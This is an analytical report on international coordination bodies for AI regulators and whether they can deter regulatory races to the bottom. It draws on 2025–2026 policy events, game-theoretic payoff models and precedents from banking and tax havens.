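# Coordination bodies among AI regulators and their effect on regulatory competition

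## Regulatory competition and the tools of coordination bodies

Regulatory competition occurs when governments set their rules, or decide how strictly to enforce them, partly to attract or keep firms that could go elsewhere. AI companies have some of this mobility because they can choose where to put data centres, research offices and legal headquarters. A coordination body is a standing organisation through which regulators from several jurisdictions exchange information and set common expectations. Proponents of one for AI hope, among other things, that it would discourage governments from competing by regulating developers leniently.

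Suppose a country's law requires an independent test of every large AI model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, before release. A developer choosing between that country and its neighbour for an investment of several billion dollars tells ministers that the test would delay its next model by four months. If they waived the test, their country would get the investment, while most of the people exposed to the untested model would live abroad. The ministers also suspect that the neighbour will agree if they refuse. Would they decide differently if both countries belonged to an organisation whose members would learn of the waiver and could penalise the country for it?

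Argentina has publicly made a broader offer. President Javier Milei told the US Chamber of Commerce in October 2026 that the country would not regulate AI, according to an Associated Press story that the broadcaster KSL carried as *Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026). Milei also wants to cut corporate income tax from 25% to 15% for AI projects of at least $1 billion. Only the promise not to regulate counts as regulatory competition, because the tax cut is an ordinary subsidy that does not change oversight. It is unclear how much the promise attracts companies. One senior official told the reporters that companies were waiting for Argentina to settle its rules on copyrighted training material and on sending personal data abroad.

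### Races and arbitrage

Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, traces regulatory competition to the economist Charles Tiebout, who in 1956 described towns competing for residents through local policies. In his account, this competition is healthy because people move to the policies they prefer and governments discover what works. According to Smuha, this result requires that governments be free to write their own rules and quick to revise them, that firms know the rules and can move cheaply, and that a rule's effects stay mostly in the place that made it. AI makes the last condition especially hard to meet. A country may see little need to guard against a system that it only exports, or against an effect, such as lost privacy, that it does not consider a harm.

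A race to the bottom is regulatory competition in which each government ends with weaker oversight than it would choose if others held firm. *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition* (Radaelli, 2004) explains it as a prisoner's dilemma, which made-up scores can illustrate. Suppose two governments each score 3 if both require testing and 2 if both waive it. If only one waives it, that government wins the investment and scores 4, while the other scores 1. Each government gains a point by waiving, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so both waive and score 2, although both would prefer 3. They would do better if both promised to require testing and kept the promise, but a promise alone doesn't change the scores, so each still has a reason to break it.

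Radaelli would rather drop the words "top" and "bottom" because people disagree about which rules are too weak. Measuring the bottom against what governments would have chosen partly avoids this problem. There can also be a race to the top, an idea Radaelli credits to David Vogel. A large market raises its standards, exporters elsewhere have to meet them, and those exporters then press their own government to impose the same standards on domestic rivals.

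Firms engage in regulatory arbitrage when they choose a jurisdiction for its lighter rules. A regulatory race also requires governments to respond. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and finance, and found only rare circumstances in which firms moved because of regulation and governments also shaped their rules to influence those moves.

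A company's threat to leave a jurisdiction can weaken regulation even if the company has no plan to move, because a minister who cannot tell whether the threat is real may relax the rules. OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will move AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes this line of argument and argues that the "regulatory clarity" investors supposedly seek is often a euphemism for minimal oversight.

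### Forms of lenient treatment

The most open form of leniency is a weak statute or none. Smuha counts a decision not to regulate as a form of regulation, since it leaves the matter to the market and developers' design choices. Anyone can read a statute, but a quick comparison of statutes can mislead. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares reporting duties by whether they name an addressee, a trigger, a period and a consequence, and evaluation duties by whether the findings have any consequence. Two countries may both require tests, but in one of them a bad result may have no legal effect.

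An exemption excuses one firm or class of firms from a general law without changing the law itself. A government may publish the exemption or put it in an investment agreement that few people outside the ministry see. Special regimes, such as the regulatory sandboxes provided for in the EU's AI Act, are a less obvious form of exemption. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests a system under a regulator's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) expects some developers to pick the national sandbox that looks least strict. Because sandboxes have a legitimate purpose, an outsider cannot infer leniency from their existence and would have to know how the supervisors behave inside them.

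Everyone can see when a government postpones the date on which a duty starts. Delay by a regulator is harder to recognize, because an investigation left idle for two years looks like the result of a staff shortage, and may well be.

Weak enforcement is the hardest form of regulatory competition to see. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a sequence of moves in which a government regulates, companies comply or evade, and the regulator then either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. The regulator can tolerate evasion without leaving a written record. It may open no cases because firms comply, because it has too few inspectors, or because it has an understanding with a minister, and these look much the same from outside.

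Radaelli makes a similar point about tax. Comparing headline rates is of little use when countries differ in their tax base, accounting methods, administration and enforcement. Firms need comparable information before they can choose between countries, so tax competition may be stronger between countries that have already harmonised a good deal. A coordination body that publishes clear comparisons of how strict its members are could therefore help firms, as well as regulators, to identify the lenient ones.

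### What a coordination body can do

The mildest tool is information exchange. Since 2002, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of the world's securities regulators, has run an agreement under which members share bank, brokerage and ownership records for investigations. IOSCO (2022) counted 129 signatories and reported that information exchanges grew from 56 in 2003 to 5,532 in 2021. These mostly concern misconduct by firms and traders, so they expose a lax regulator only indirectly, for instance when it cannot produce the records that others request. Flanagan (2013) reported that IOSCO resolved to penalize non-signatories by suspending their votes and committee seats and stopping them from nominating candidates for leadership posts. These penalties affect the regulator, but the finance ministry and the firms that benefit from lenient treatment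 may hardly notice them.

In peer review, other members or the body's own staff assess a member's laws and supervision. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, calls its reviews mutual evaluations. Those of Austria, Italy and Singapore were on the agenda of its February 2026 plenary. Public listing, in which the body names jurisdictions that fall short, goes further. At the same meeting, FATF (2026) added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea to its list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, usually known as the grey list. Countries on that list have committed to fix specified weaknesses by agreed dates. FATF calls for action on countries with more serious failings, which it lists separately.

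Conditional market access means letting firms or products in only if their home jurisdiction meets an agreed standard. The European Commission does something similar with personal data. As Smuha describes, it recognises certain countries' data protection rules as adequate by the standard of EU law, which allows data to flow freely to those countries. The Commission is the EU's executive, not a group of regulators, so this is an imperfect example of a coordination body using the tool.

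The strongest legal power is binding override, which lets a coordination body change or replace a member regulator's decision. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, can settle certain disputes among them with a decision that the authority in charge of the case must follow.

The tools differ in who pays for them.

| Tool | Cost to the lenient government | Cost to firms | Cost to the members who act | Example |
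|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information exchange | Less secrecy | A higher chance of investigation | Staff time spent on requests | IOSCO |
| Peer review | Staff time, embarrassment among peers | Little directly | Assessors' time, some friction | FATF's mutual evaluations |
| Public listing | Damaged reputation, pressure to legislate | Wary foreign partners | Diplomatic friction | FATF's grey list |
| Conditional market access | Less appeal as a base for exporters | Lost sales, or extra work to keep them | Loss of the excluded products or services | European Commission's data adequacy decisions |
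| Binding override | Loss of control over the case | Any stricter duty or fine that results | Exposure to the same power themselves | European Data Protection Board |

A public list that banks take seriously may hurt a country more than an override that nobody dares to use, even though the override ranks higher legally. Conditional market access is attractive because it also hurts the firm that asked for leniency. But the members who shut the product out lose too, which gives them a reason not to enforce the condition.

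### From detection to deterrence

For any of these tools to work against a lenient offer, several things have to happen in order:

1. Other members, or the body's staff, detect the leniency.
2. A cost follows, for the government or for firms it cares about.
3. The cost exceeds what the government gains from being lenient.
4. The government changes course, in its enforcement as well as in its statutes.
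5. The activity does not simply move to a jurisdiction that the body does not reach, which is called leakage.

The early steps depend on each other. If the ministry in the example above values the investment at $100 million and sees a one-in-five chance that anyone will find out about the waiver, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to outweigh the expected gain. Better detection and heavier penalties can therefore substitute for each other up to a point, but even large penalties won't deter anyone if the body has no means of detection.

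Most research tests only one link in the chain. IOSCO's count of exchanges shows that regulators use the channel, but it provides little evidence of whether they catch each other being lenient. Evidence that countries pass new laws after a public listing supports the fourth step, but does not show that anybody enforces those laws. Money that leaves one tax haven may have moved to another. Because every link has to hold, a body can succeed at one and still achieve nothing overall, whereas a clear failure at one link is strong evidence that the body is ineffective.

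Successful deterrence is also hard to measure, because the government never makes the offer and researchers have no event to count. No research design fully removes this difficulty.

### How AI differs from banking and shipping

Much of the evidence on coordination bodies comes from industries in which inspectors can physically reach what they regulate, such as shipping, where a ship has to enter a port. An AI developer can run a model in one country and serve users in another over the internet, with no cargo for customs to stop. The usual distinction is between the home jurisdiction, where a firm is based and supervised, and the host jurisdiction, where people use its products. An AI company may also train its model in a third jurisdiction and run it in a fourth. A researcher at an Argentine environmental group told the Associated Press that the computing capacity planned for Patagonia would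 be exported to wherever OpenAI or other companies needed it, so Argentina could house the machines while the effects fell on users elsewhere. Host governments keep some power, since they can fine a company or order it to withdraw a service. Governments can also try to regulate remote use. The US issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips on November 16, 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*.

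Copying is a harder problem because no regulator can recall every copy of a model's weights once the developer has published them. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. When a grey-listed country improves its banking supervision, the improvements apply to the same banks, but if a coordination body learns of a testing waiver after the weights are published, tightening the rules will affect only later models. The body would have to detect the waiver before release, and a peer review every few years is badly suited to that. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) instead proposes using hardware, with wider market access as a reward for manufacturers that build oversight features into their chips. It identifies adoption, more than technical feasibility, as the main obstacle.

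Computing power makes coordination bodies' job easier in some ways. Training the largest models takes many specialised chips, which sit in a limited number of very large data centres that are hard to hide and slow to move. Smuha expected the cost of relocating AI resources to be considerable, partly because of the energy infrastructure they need. The Polish company Green Capital plans a $3 billion data centre in Patagonia but does not expect to begin construction until around 2028. At its projected peak, the campus would use about 2.7 times as much electricity in a year as the city of Buenos Aires used in 2025. A company cannot easily threaten to move such a site once it is running, but it can threaten to build elsewhere before construction begins. The temptation to bend a rule is probably greatest then, because so much money depends on a single decision.

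Finally, the largest developers are based in two powerful states, the United States and China. Many tax havens and countries that register foreign-owned ships are small and depend on larger economies that can put pressure on them. An AI body would have to either put similar pressure on the United States or China, or do without it where it matters most. A powerful state can also be the lenient one. Lancieri and colleagues read the US executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several earlier AI safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to shift operations there. Such a state can also discourage its own companies from going abroad, for reasons that have little to do with safety. On November 20, 2026, President Trump said that US technology companies building AI data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax", but gave no details. Such a tax could make Argentina's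 offer less attractive to American companies without any coordination body.

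## Do jurisdictions compete for AI developers with lenient rules?

Argentina is unusual in openly promising not to regulate AI. Most governments that have loosened their AI rules since January 2025 gave reasons other than attracting companies, such as late technical standards or rivalry with China. The AI companies whose recent moves are best documented mostly went where their customers were. There is therefore little evidence that jurisdictions use lenient rules to compete for developers, although quiet non-enforcement would be hard to detect even if it were common.

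### What theory predicts

In 2021, Smuha checked AI against the conditions for healthy regulatory competition and found that only one clearly held. States are free to write their own rules because no international body can overrule them. Information about those rules is public but so complex that it favours companies with specialised lawyers. National governments revise rules more slowly than the towns in Tiebout's model, and the EU needs 27 countries to cooperate. Company law and immigration rules also make it harder for companies to move. Smuha called it "doubtful" that the conditions were present and noted that nobody had good evidence on how easily AI firms could switch jurisdictions.

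Harmful competition can occur without these conditions, since they are only required for the healthy kind. High moving costs weaken both kinds because fewer firms can respond to an offer. Harm that falls abroad strengthens competition through lenient rules, because the government that grants the leniency bears less of the harm. A country where moving costs are high and the harm falls abroad might attract few developers and still have little reason to refuse one that asked for a waiver.

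Smuha saw no ruthless race to the bottom at the time. Governments were publishing ethics guidelines, the OECD had adopted common AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 had endorsed a similar set a month later. But these texts were voluntary and committed their signatories to very little, so they are weak evidence of what governments do when strict rules might drive away investment.

Lancieri and colleagues treat the problem as two linked games. The local game is the sequence of regulation, evasion and enforcement described earlier, except that companies can also leave the market. In the global game, governments also compete for investment, and companies play them off against each other. This can lead to separate national regimes that tolerate some arbitrage, harmonised rules, one large market setting the standard for everyone, or markets so different that companies must build a separate product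 for each. Lancieri and colleagues expect an outcome close to the last, with countries guarding their independence over computing infrastructure and training data while cooperating where they benefit from it. Lancieri's *AI regulation* (2025), the journal article on this research, adds that countries with similar interests may harmonise their rules in clubs.

The model suggests that if governments are competing for developers, we should see some of them relax their rules to keep or attract firms, and some firms move to jurisdictions with lighter rules. It does not estimate how likely each of its outcomes is.

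### Relaxations since January 2025

President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. He also ordered an AI action plan that month. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that Trump described AI safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership". In Paris that February, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their militaries. Lancieri and colleagues suspected that the motive was to attract companies from abroad. That may have played a part, but many of the leading developers were already American, and the stated reasons fit a desire to help domestic companies move faster at least as well as a desire to attract foreign ones.

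The stated goal of Trump's order of December 11, 2025 was "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026). The order created a task force to sue US states over their AI laws and directed officials to withhold broadband funds, about $21 billion in all, from states whose AI laws the government considers onerous. Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) describes a motive other than competition for firms, namely the industry's fear that conflicting state laws would slow its growth. The funding condition resembles a coordination body's penalty, except that it penalizes strict rules rather than lenient ones. Its legal basis is disputed, and by late November 2026 Congress had not passed a statute to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President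 or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Colorado comes closer to the pattern of a race. Its 2024 law would have made companies assess and disclose the risk of discrimination when AI influences decisions such as hiring or lending. On May 14, 2026, before the law took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. Lawmakers had passed the replacement amid worries that heavy regulation was driving businesses out of the state, according to Colorado Politics' *Fate of new AI regulation bill in Colorado* (2026). In February, the data-analysis company Palantir had announced it was moving its headquarters from Denver to Miami. In its annual report, the company had compared Colorado's oversight to the EU's AI Act and warned that compliance might be "difficult, onerous, and costly".

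It is far from clear that the AI law drove Palantir away. Colorado Politics' *Potential clues?* (2026) reported that the company gave little reason for the move, and Florida's lower taxes are another plausible explanation. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026) reported that the new head office was at first a co-working space, so the address may have moved well before much of the work did. The law also applied to companies doing business in Colorado, so Palantir could not have escaped it just by moving its headquarters. A local business foundation counted a net loss of 34 public company headquarters since 2022, but that figure covers every industry and includes departures before the law existed.

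Colorado also had a more immediate reason to act. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state over the law on April 9, and the US Justice Department joined the challenge on April 24. Three days later a court order paused enforcement, and lawmakers introduced the replacement on May 1, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026). Polis had signed the original law with reservations, and the previous autumn he had set up a working group on changing it. Fear of losing companies probably made the vote easier, but the lawsuit better explains the timing.

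The EU relaxed its AI Act by delaying the duties for uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July moved the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Council, which represents the member governments, also presented the change as a step towards "a more competitive European Union" in a statement published as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

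The official explanation is credible. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer cited in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, considered the original deadline practically impossible to meet. But companies had also lobbied for relief. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports an analysis by two campaign groups that found 69% of the European Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. This shows who had access to officials, but not how much they influenced the text. Some critics think the EU conceded too little. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real".

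The delay would be an odd way to attract AI developers to the EU. The AI Act covers any company that sells into the EU, so a Californian firm gains as much from the later dates as one that moves to Paris. The amendment also left in force the main duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2, 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The delay may still make the EU a more attractive place to sell high-risk systems, and it gives companies a reason to launch them early. For example, a hiring system that reaches the market before December 2027 can stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely unless its design changes significantly.

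Over the same period, other governments tightened their rules or considered doing so. New York enacted a law on advanced AI models in December 2025. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law requiring large developers to disclose risks and undergo independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). Illinois had relatively little to lose, since the largest developers are based elsewhere. California is a better test of whether jurisdictions compete through lenient rules because several of those developers are based there, and it too has passed a transparency law for advanced models. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes May 2026 reports that even the Trump administration was considering mandatory government clearance before the release of some models, out of concern that a new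 Anthropic model, Mythos, might speed up cyberattacks.

### Where AI companies go

More than 40 AI companies opened or announced an office in Singapore in 2026, according to a Bloomberg News count in The Business Times' *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong*. Almost half are American, and most of those chose Singapore for their first office in Asia. To attract such companies, Singapore's Economic Development Board gives each newcomer an account manager, who helps it find lawyers and recruiters and introduces it to banks and state agencies. The regional head of the startup Sierra said the company could have needed years to get such introductions on its own. Singapore also offers access to customers across the region and to American AI services that are not available in Hong Kong.

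Weak rules do not appear among these attractions. Regulators question newcomers about where they collect data and how security rules apply, and an executive at JPMorgan Chase, which has invested heavily in Singapore, presented the country's experience in balancing innovation with governance as a strength. Still, many of these offices may do little of the work that AI safety rules cover. Five of Anthropic's first 12 job postings in Singapore were in sales, and most of the others were in finance. A sales office has to be near its customers, so these postings are weak evidence of where a company would train a model if rules were its main concern.

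Austria has tried to attract an AI developer by offering legal certainty. After the US government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Proell, urged the European Commission to explore bringing Anthropic to the EU. In his letter, Proell offered legal certainty, market access, capital and shared values, according to Telegraph India's *Austria calls on European Union to host Anthropic amid US restrictions*. He did not mention lighter rules or explain how the move could happen.

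This suggests that predictable law can be a selling point when the home government is unpredictable, but one minister's letter is not evidence that it attracts developers. Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, doubts that relocation would free a developer from American pressure. The United States controls roughly three-quarters of the computing power used for the most advanced AI, and American companies supply about 70% of Europe's cloud market. A developer could move its staff and legal headquarters to Vienna and still depend on chips and data centres that Washington can restrict.

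Companies can also press a government by withholding a product. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching some of their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. A company that does this loses some sales, but it can reverse the decision quickly and doesn't have to move anyone, so the threat is more credible than relocation. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company is avoiding a real legal risk, lobbying, or finishing the product for its home market first.

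OpenAI's chief executive went further in May 2023, saying the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. OpenAI did not leave. Like the withheld launches, the threat concerned market access rather than the location of the developer's laboratories, so it is poor evidence of regulatory arbitrage. It does show that a company can pressure lawmakers even when it has no other jurisdiction to move to.

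### How much a company gains by moving

The main objection to the idea of a race is that companies must follow a large market's rules for what they sell there, wherever they are based. If making separate versions is expensive, they may also apply the same standard everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, in reference to the EU. For example, Apple switched its phones to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Smuha gives data protection as another example, since many countries adopted laws similar to the EU's, partly so that their companies could serve its market of roughly 500 million consumers.

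Moving to a lenient country is much less valuable for a developer with European customers, because a company that moved to Buenos Aires would still have to meet EU rules for every model it sold in Europe. Fines for practices that the AI Act bans, such as social scoring, can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The company could avoid these rules by giving up the European market, but few countries could offer enough to make up for that loss.

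Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the AI Act will become a worldwide standard soon, because governments treat AI as a security and industrial policy issue. Developers can also switch off a feature for European users far more cheaply than Apple could make two kinds of phone. But these points mostly affect the part of the Brussels effect in which companies apply EU rules outside Europe. Even if no company does that, EU rules can remove much of the incentive to relocate, because developers that move must still follow them to sell in Europe.

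Many of the activities that matter for safety take place before a model is sold. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development that precede a model's release on the EU market. Suppose a developer trains a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems, then uses it only inside the company for six months. If someone steals the model during that time, the victims may live anywhere, but European regulators have no sale on which to base a duty. The country where the computers are located has the authority to enter the building, inspect them and demand security measures.

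Home governments also have powers that hosts lack. Toma describes how the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models disrupted businesses and governments across Europe within weeks. European regulators could not have lifted the restrictions. A home government that can withhold a model from the rest of the world could instead require tests before training or internal use. It could also require nothing, leaving hosts to rely on whatever the company told them.

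Enforcement also depends on location, even when the law is the same everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues claim that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented it from enforcing EU data protection law. If they are right, a company can benefit from where it is based even though the same rules apply elsewhere. Comparing statutes would not reveal this advantage, nor would counting relocations if the company had chosen its base years earlier for tax reasons.

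The Brussels effect and the reply to it suggest that countries have little to offer developers by relaxing rules on finished products, which foreign markets can impose anyway. The greater concern is that countries will compete by leaving training, internal use and security unregulated. Because data centres are hard to move, such leniency is more likely to influence where a company builds next, or to favour a company already there, than to draw existing facilities away.

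### Deregulating to win a race

A government may be lenient towards companies it already hosts because it wants them to beat companies in a rival country. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it defeats its own purpose. According to the paper, deregulation makes strategic sense only if rules slow developers down, the lead gained by removing them lasts, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall.

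The article argues against a lasting lead by citing the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that drops oversight gains a few months, then faces a rival with similar capabilities after giving up its own safeguards. However, the figure comes from early 2025, and a small gap can also support the opposite conclusion. A minister who believes a slight lead at the right moment will be decisive has more reason to fear a four-month testing delay when the rival is close behind.

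The claim that good rules don't hold back innovation rests on weaker evidence. Much of the research concerns environmental regulation, as the article acknowledges, and one review it cites found generally small effects on competitiveness. Small effects would support the argument, but AI developers may differ from car makers or power plants. The article also claims that investment flows towards regulated markets, but by Toma's figures, private AI investment in the United States is nearly ten times that in the EU. This doesn't prove that lighter rules attract money, because the United States also has deeper capital markets and far more computing power.

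The security argument is the most important one for international coordination. According to the article, deregulation is likely to spread tools for cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, and could later make biological weapons easier to obtain and eventually lead to AI systems that nobody can control. Each country would face these dangers from its own companies as well as its rival's, so two governments that deregulate to become safer could both end up less safe.

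If the article is right, some governments misjudge their interests, and a coordination body could help by giving them better evidence about the risks, perhaps without imposing penalties. If speed does bring a decisive advantage, the body's task is much harder. A penalty large enough to stop a small country from waiving a test for a $3 billion data centre would hardly deter a great power that thought its security depended on the same waiver.

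## Formal models of coordination among competing regulators

Formal models can show how a government's gain from leniency, the chance of detection and the size of the penalty trade off against each other, but not how large each is in practice. Economists have built such models for bank regulators and tax havens. Models of AI regulation mostly leave out competition between governments, so this section has to rely mainly on the older work on banks and tax havens.

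### A game between two governments

This illustration uses invented numbers. Two governments, A and B, each choose to regulate AI developers strictly or leniently. The payoffs combine everything a government cares about, including investment and safety.

| | B is strict | B is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 5, B gets 13 |
| A is lenient | A gets 13, B gets 5 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

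As in Radaelli's prisoner's dilemma, each government gets a higher payoff from leniency whether the other is strict (13 instead of 10) or lenient (7 instead of 5). Leniency is therefore the dominant strategy, and both governments end up with 7.

Now suppose both governments belong to a coordination body that detects leniency with probability p and then imposes a penalty worth s. A lenient government's expected penalty is ps. Leniency gains it 3 against a strict neighbour and 2 against a lenient one, so strictness becomes dominant once ps exceeds 3. The body must therefore detect leniency more than 60% of the time if s is 5, but only more than 10% of the time if s is 30.

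A penalty that is too small can do harm. If ps is 2.5, a government still gains by undercutting a strict neighbour (10.5 instead of 10), but now loses by matching a lenient one (4.5 instead of 5). The stable outcome is then one strict government and one lenient one. The strict government gets 5, less than the 7 it would get without the coordination body.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help AI companies cooperate on safety, and they apply to governments too. One is trust. The other four correspond to numbers in the table: a high payoff when everyone cooperates (10), a low one when nobody does (7), a small loss for whoever cooperates alone (and gets 5), and a small gain from exploiting others' cooperation (3). A penalty reduces the gain from exploiting others. Compensating a strict government for lost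 investment would reduce its loss from cooperating alone, but its neighbour would still gain 3 by undercutting it.

### When information is enough

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so a lenient one may lose its neighbour's cooperation later. Suppose both start out strict, and each turns lenient for good once it notices leniency in the other. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next period relative to the current one. A government that stays strict gets 10 in every period. One that turns lenient gets 13 for the k periods before its neighbour notices, and 7 from then on. Staying strict is at least as good when

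10 ≥ 13(1 − δ^k) + 7δ^k,

which simplifies to δ^k ≥ 0.5. Leniency brings an extra 3 per period before the neighbour notices and costs 3 per period afterwards, so the later periods need at least half of the total weight.

δ has to be at least 0.5 if the neighbour notices after one period, and at least about 0.84 if it takes four. If a period is a year, a neighbour that notices within three years deters a government whose δ is 0.8, but one that takes four years does not. Ministers who expect to lose the next election probably have a lower δ, so only quick detection would deter them.

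This is the best theoretical argument for coordination bodies that have no power to punish. A body that shortens the lag from four years to one can make strictness stable just by passing on information. However, the result depends on generous assumptions. Mutual leniency is also stable in this game, so information alone will not end a race that has already started. In addition, a neighbour that mistakes a staff shortage for deliberate leniency abandons its own rules permanently.

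The gain may also come all at once. If winning a large data centre makes the first lenient period worth 30 instead of 13, δ must be at least about 0.87, even if the neighbour notices after one period. A coordination body that learns of a waiver before the company commits to a site would be much more useful than one that reports it a year later.

### Jurisdictions outside the body

If a third jurisdiction stays outside the body and regulates leniently, it draws some firms away when both members are strict. The members' payoff from mutual strictness falls from 10 to 8, while the other payoffs stay the same. Undercutting a strict neighbour now gains 5 (13 instead of 8), so ps must exceed 5 to deter it. A penalty of 5 is no longer enough, even if detection is certain. In the repeated game, δ^k must be at least 5/6, so δ must be at least about 0.83 if the neighbour notices after one period and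 about 0.96 if it takes four.

The members still get a higher payoff from mutual strictness (8) than from mutual leniency (7). If the outsider lowered their payoff from strictness by more than 3, they would do better if they were all lenient, and the body would have no purpose. How many jurisdictions have to join before the members gain from cooperating?

In *Regulatory Competition and International Cooperation*, Genschel and Plümper (1997) argue that whether cooperation succeeds depends mainly on the size of this smallest viable coalition. They compare two attempts to stop regulatory competition in finance. In the 1980s, central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel wanted a common minimum for the capital banks hold to absorb losses. Talks stalled in 1986, so the United States and Britain made their own agreement, then brought in Japan. The three hinted that foreign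 banks might lose access to their markets unless they met the standard. The other members gave in, and the group adopted the Basel accord in July 1988. Three countries were enough because no international bank could give up New York, London and Tokyo all at once.

In 1989 the European Commission proposed a common 15% tax on interest income, but the Community failed to agree on it. Savers could move deposits to Luxembourg, or outside the Community to Switzerland or the Channel Islands, at little cost, so a few willing countries could not gain by adopting the tax without the others. Belgium cut its own rate from 25% to 10% in 1990 to stop money moving to Luxembourg.

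Genschel and Plümper conclude that formal powers do not explain the difference, because the Community was the stronger institution and both groups needed unanimity. Two cases are too few to establish this. The hint about market access was also a threat of punishment, but it came from three jurisdictions with large markets, acting together, and did not depend on any legal power of the Basel group.

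Genschel and Plümper also examine how a coalition's growth affects outsiders. Cooperation can be self-stimulating, meaning each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. About 100 states eventually followed the Basel accord, because rating agencies began to use it to judge whether banks were sound. Banks with little capital then paid more to borrow, and governments outside the group adopted the standard to help their banks prove they were solvent. Tax cooperation is self-limiting. A haven earns little when it competes with many others, so each one that joins the coalition makes staying out more profitable for the rest, and the last one left can earn a great deal.

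The same framework explains races to the top. If one country gains from stricter rules even when nobody follows, the smallest viable coalition is a single country and there is no race to the bottom. Genschel and Plümper's example is California's car emission rules, which other states followed. An AI regulator with a large market may be in this position when it regulates products, but probably not when it regulates training and internal use.

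*Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) models what the last remaining haven gains. In the model, a high-tax country tries to buy out two havens that earn fees by hiding investors' money. Some investors will use only one particular haven, while others choose whichever is cheaper.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tax rate is 30%, each of two havens has 10 units of loyal capital, and another 30 units go wherever the fee is lower. Competition for those 30 units pushes each haven's expected profit down to 3, the amount it could earn by charging only its loyal investors the full 30%. If one haven closes, the other can charge all 40 remaining units the full 30% and earn 12. The country can buy out both havens for 3 each, or 6 in total, with a joint offer that takes effect only if both accept. If it buys out one haven first, the other will demand 12, so the total is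 at least 15.

The country may therefore stop halfway, and Elsayyad and Konrad show that this can leave it worse off than if it had never started. If it cannot make a joint offer, approaching the larger haven first is cheaper. Elsayyad and Konrad model payments instead of penalties mainly for simplicity, but the remaining haven's gain would also make that haven harder to deter with a penalty.

How well this describes AI depends on which activity is moving between jurisdictions. Genschel and Plümper explain that taking deposits needs little infrastructure or expertise, whereas lending clusters in a few financial centres. Training a frontier model is more like lending in this respect, while registering a company or running a finished model on a server is more like taking deposits. A small coalition might therefore be able to maintain a common rule on training but not one on where companies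 register.

### Why members may not punish

So far, members have lost nothing when the body imposes a penalty. Suppose instead that punishing B lowers A's payoff by 1, for example because A must shut out a useful AI product. By the time A decides, B has already been lenient, so A gets 5 if it does nothing and 4 if it punishes. If the game is played once, A does nothing. B knows this in advance, so it expects no penalty even if the treaty specifies one of 30.

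Repetition helps if punishment makes B strict again. A then loses 1 now and gains 5 in each later period (10 instead of 5), which is worthwhile for any δ above about 0.17. In a large body, each member may gain much less. If B's return to strictness is worth only 0.5 per period to each of the others, punishing alone is worthwhile only for δ above about 0.67. Even then, each member would rather another did the punishing, and if they all wait, B goes unpunished.

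Companies can make punishment less effective too. Johannesen (2008), in *Why the fiscal barriers protecting us from tax havens are missing*, asks why most rich countries do not tax the payments that companies use to shift profits to havens. In the model, multinationals avoid one country's tax by routing payments through other countries, and governments respond by setting their taxes lower than would be best. An AI developer that lost access to one member's market might similarly sell into it through a subsidiary or reseller in another.

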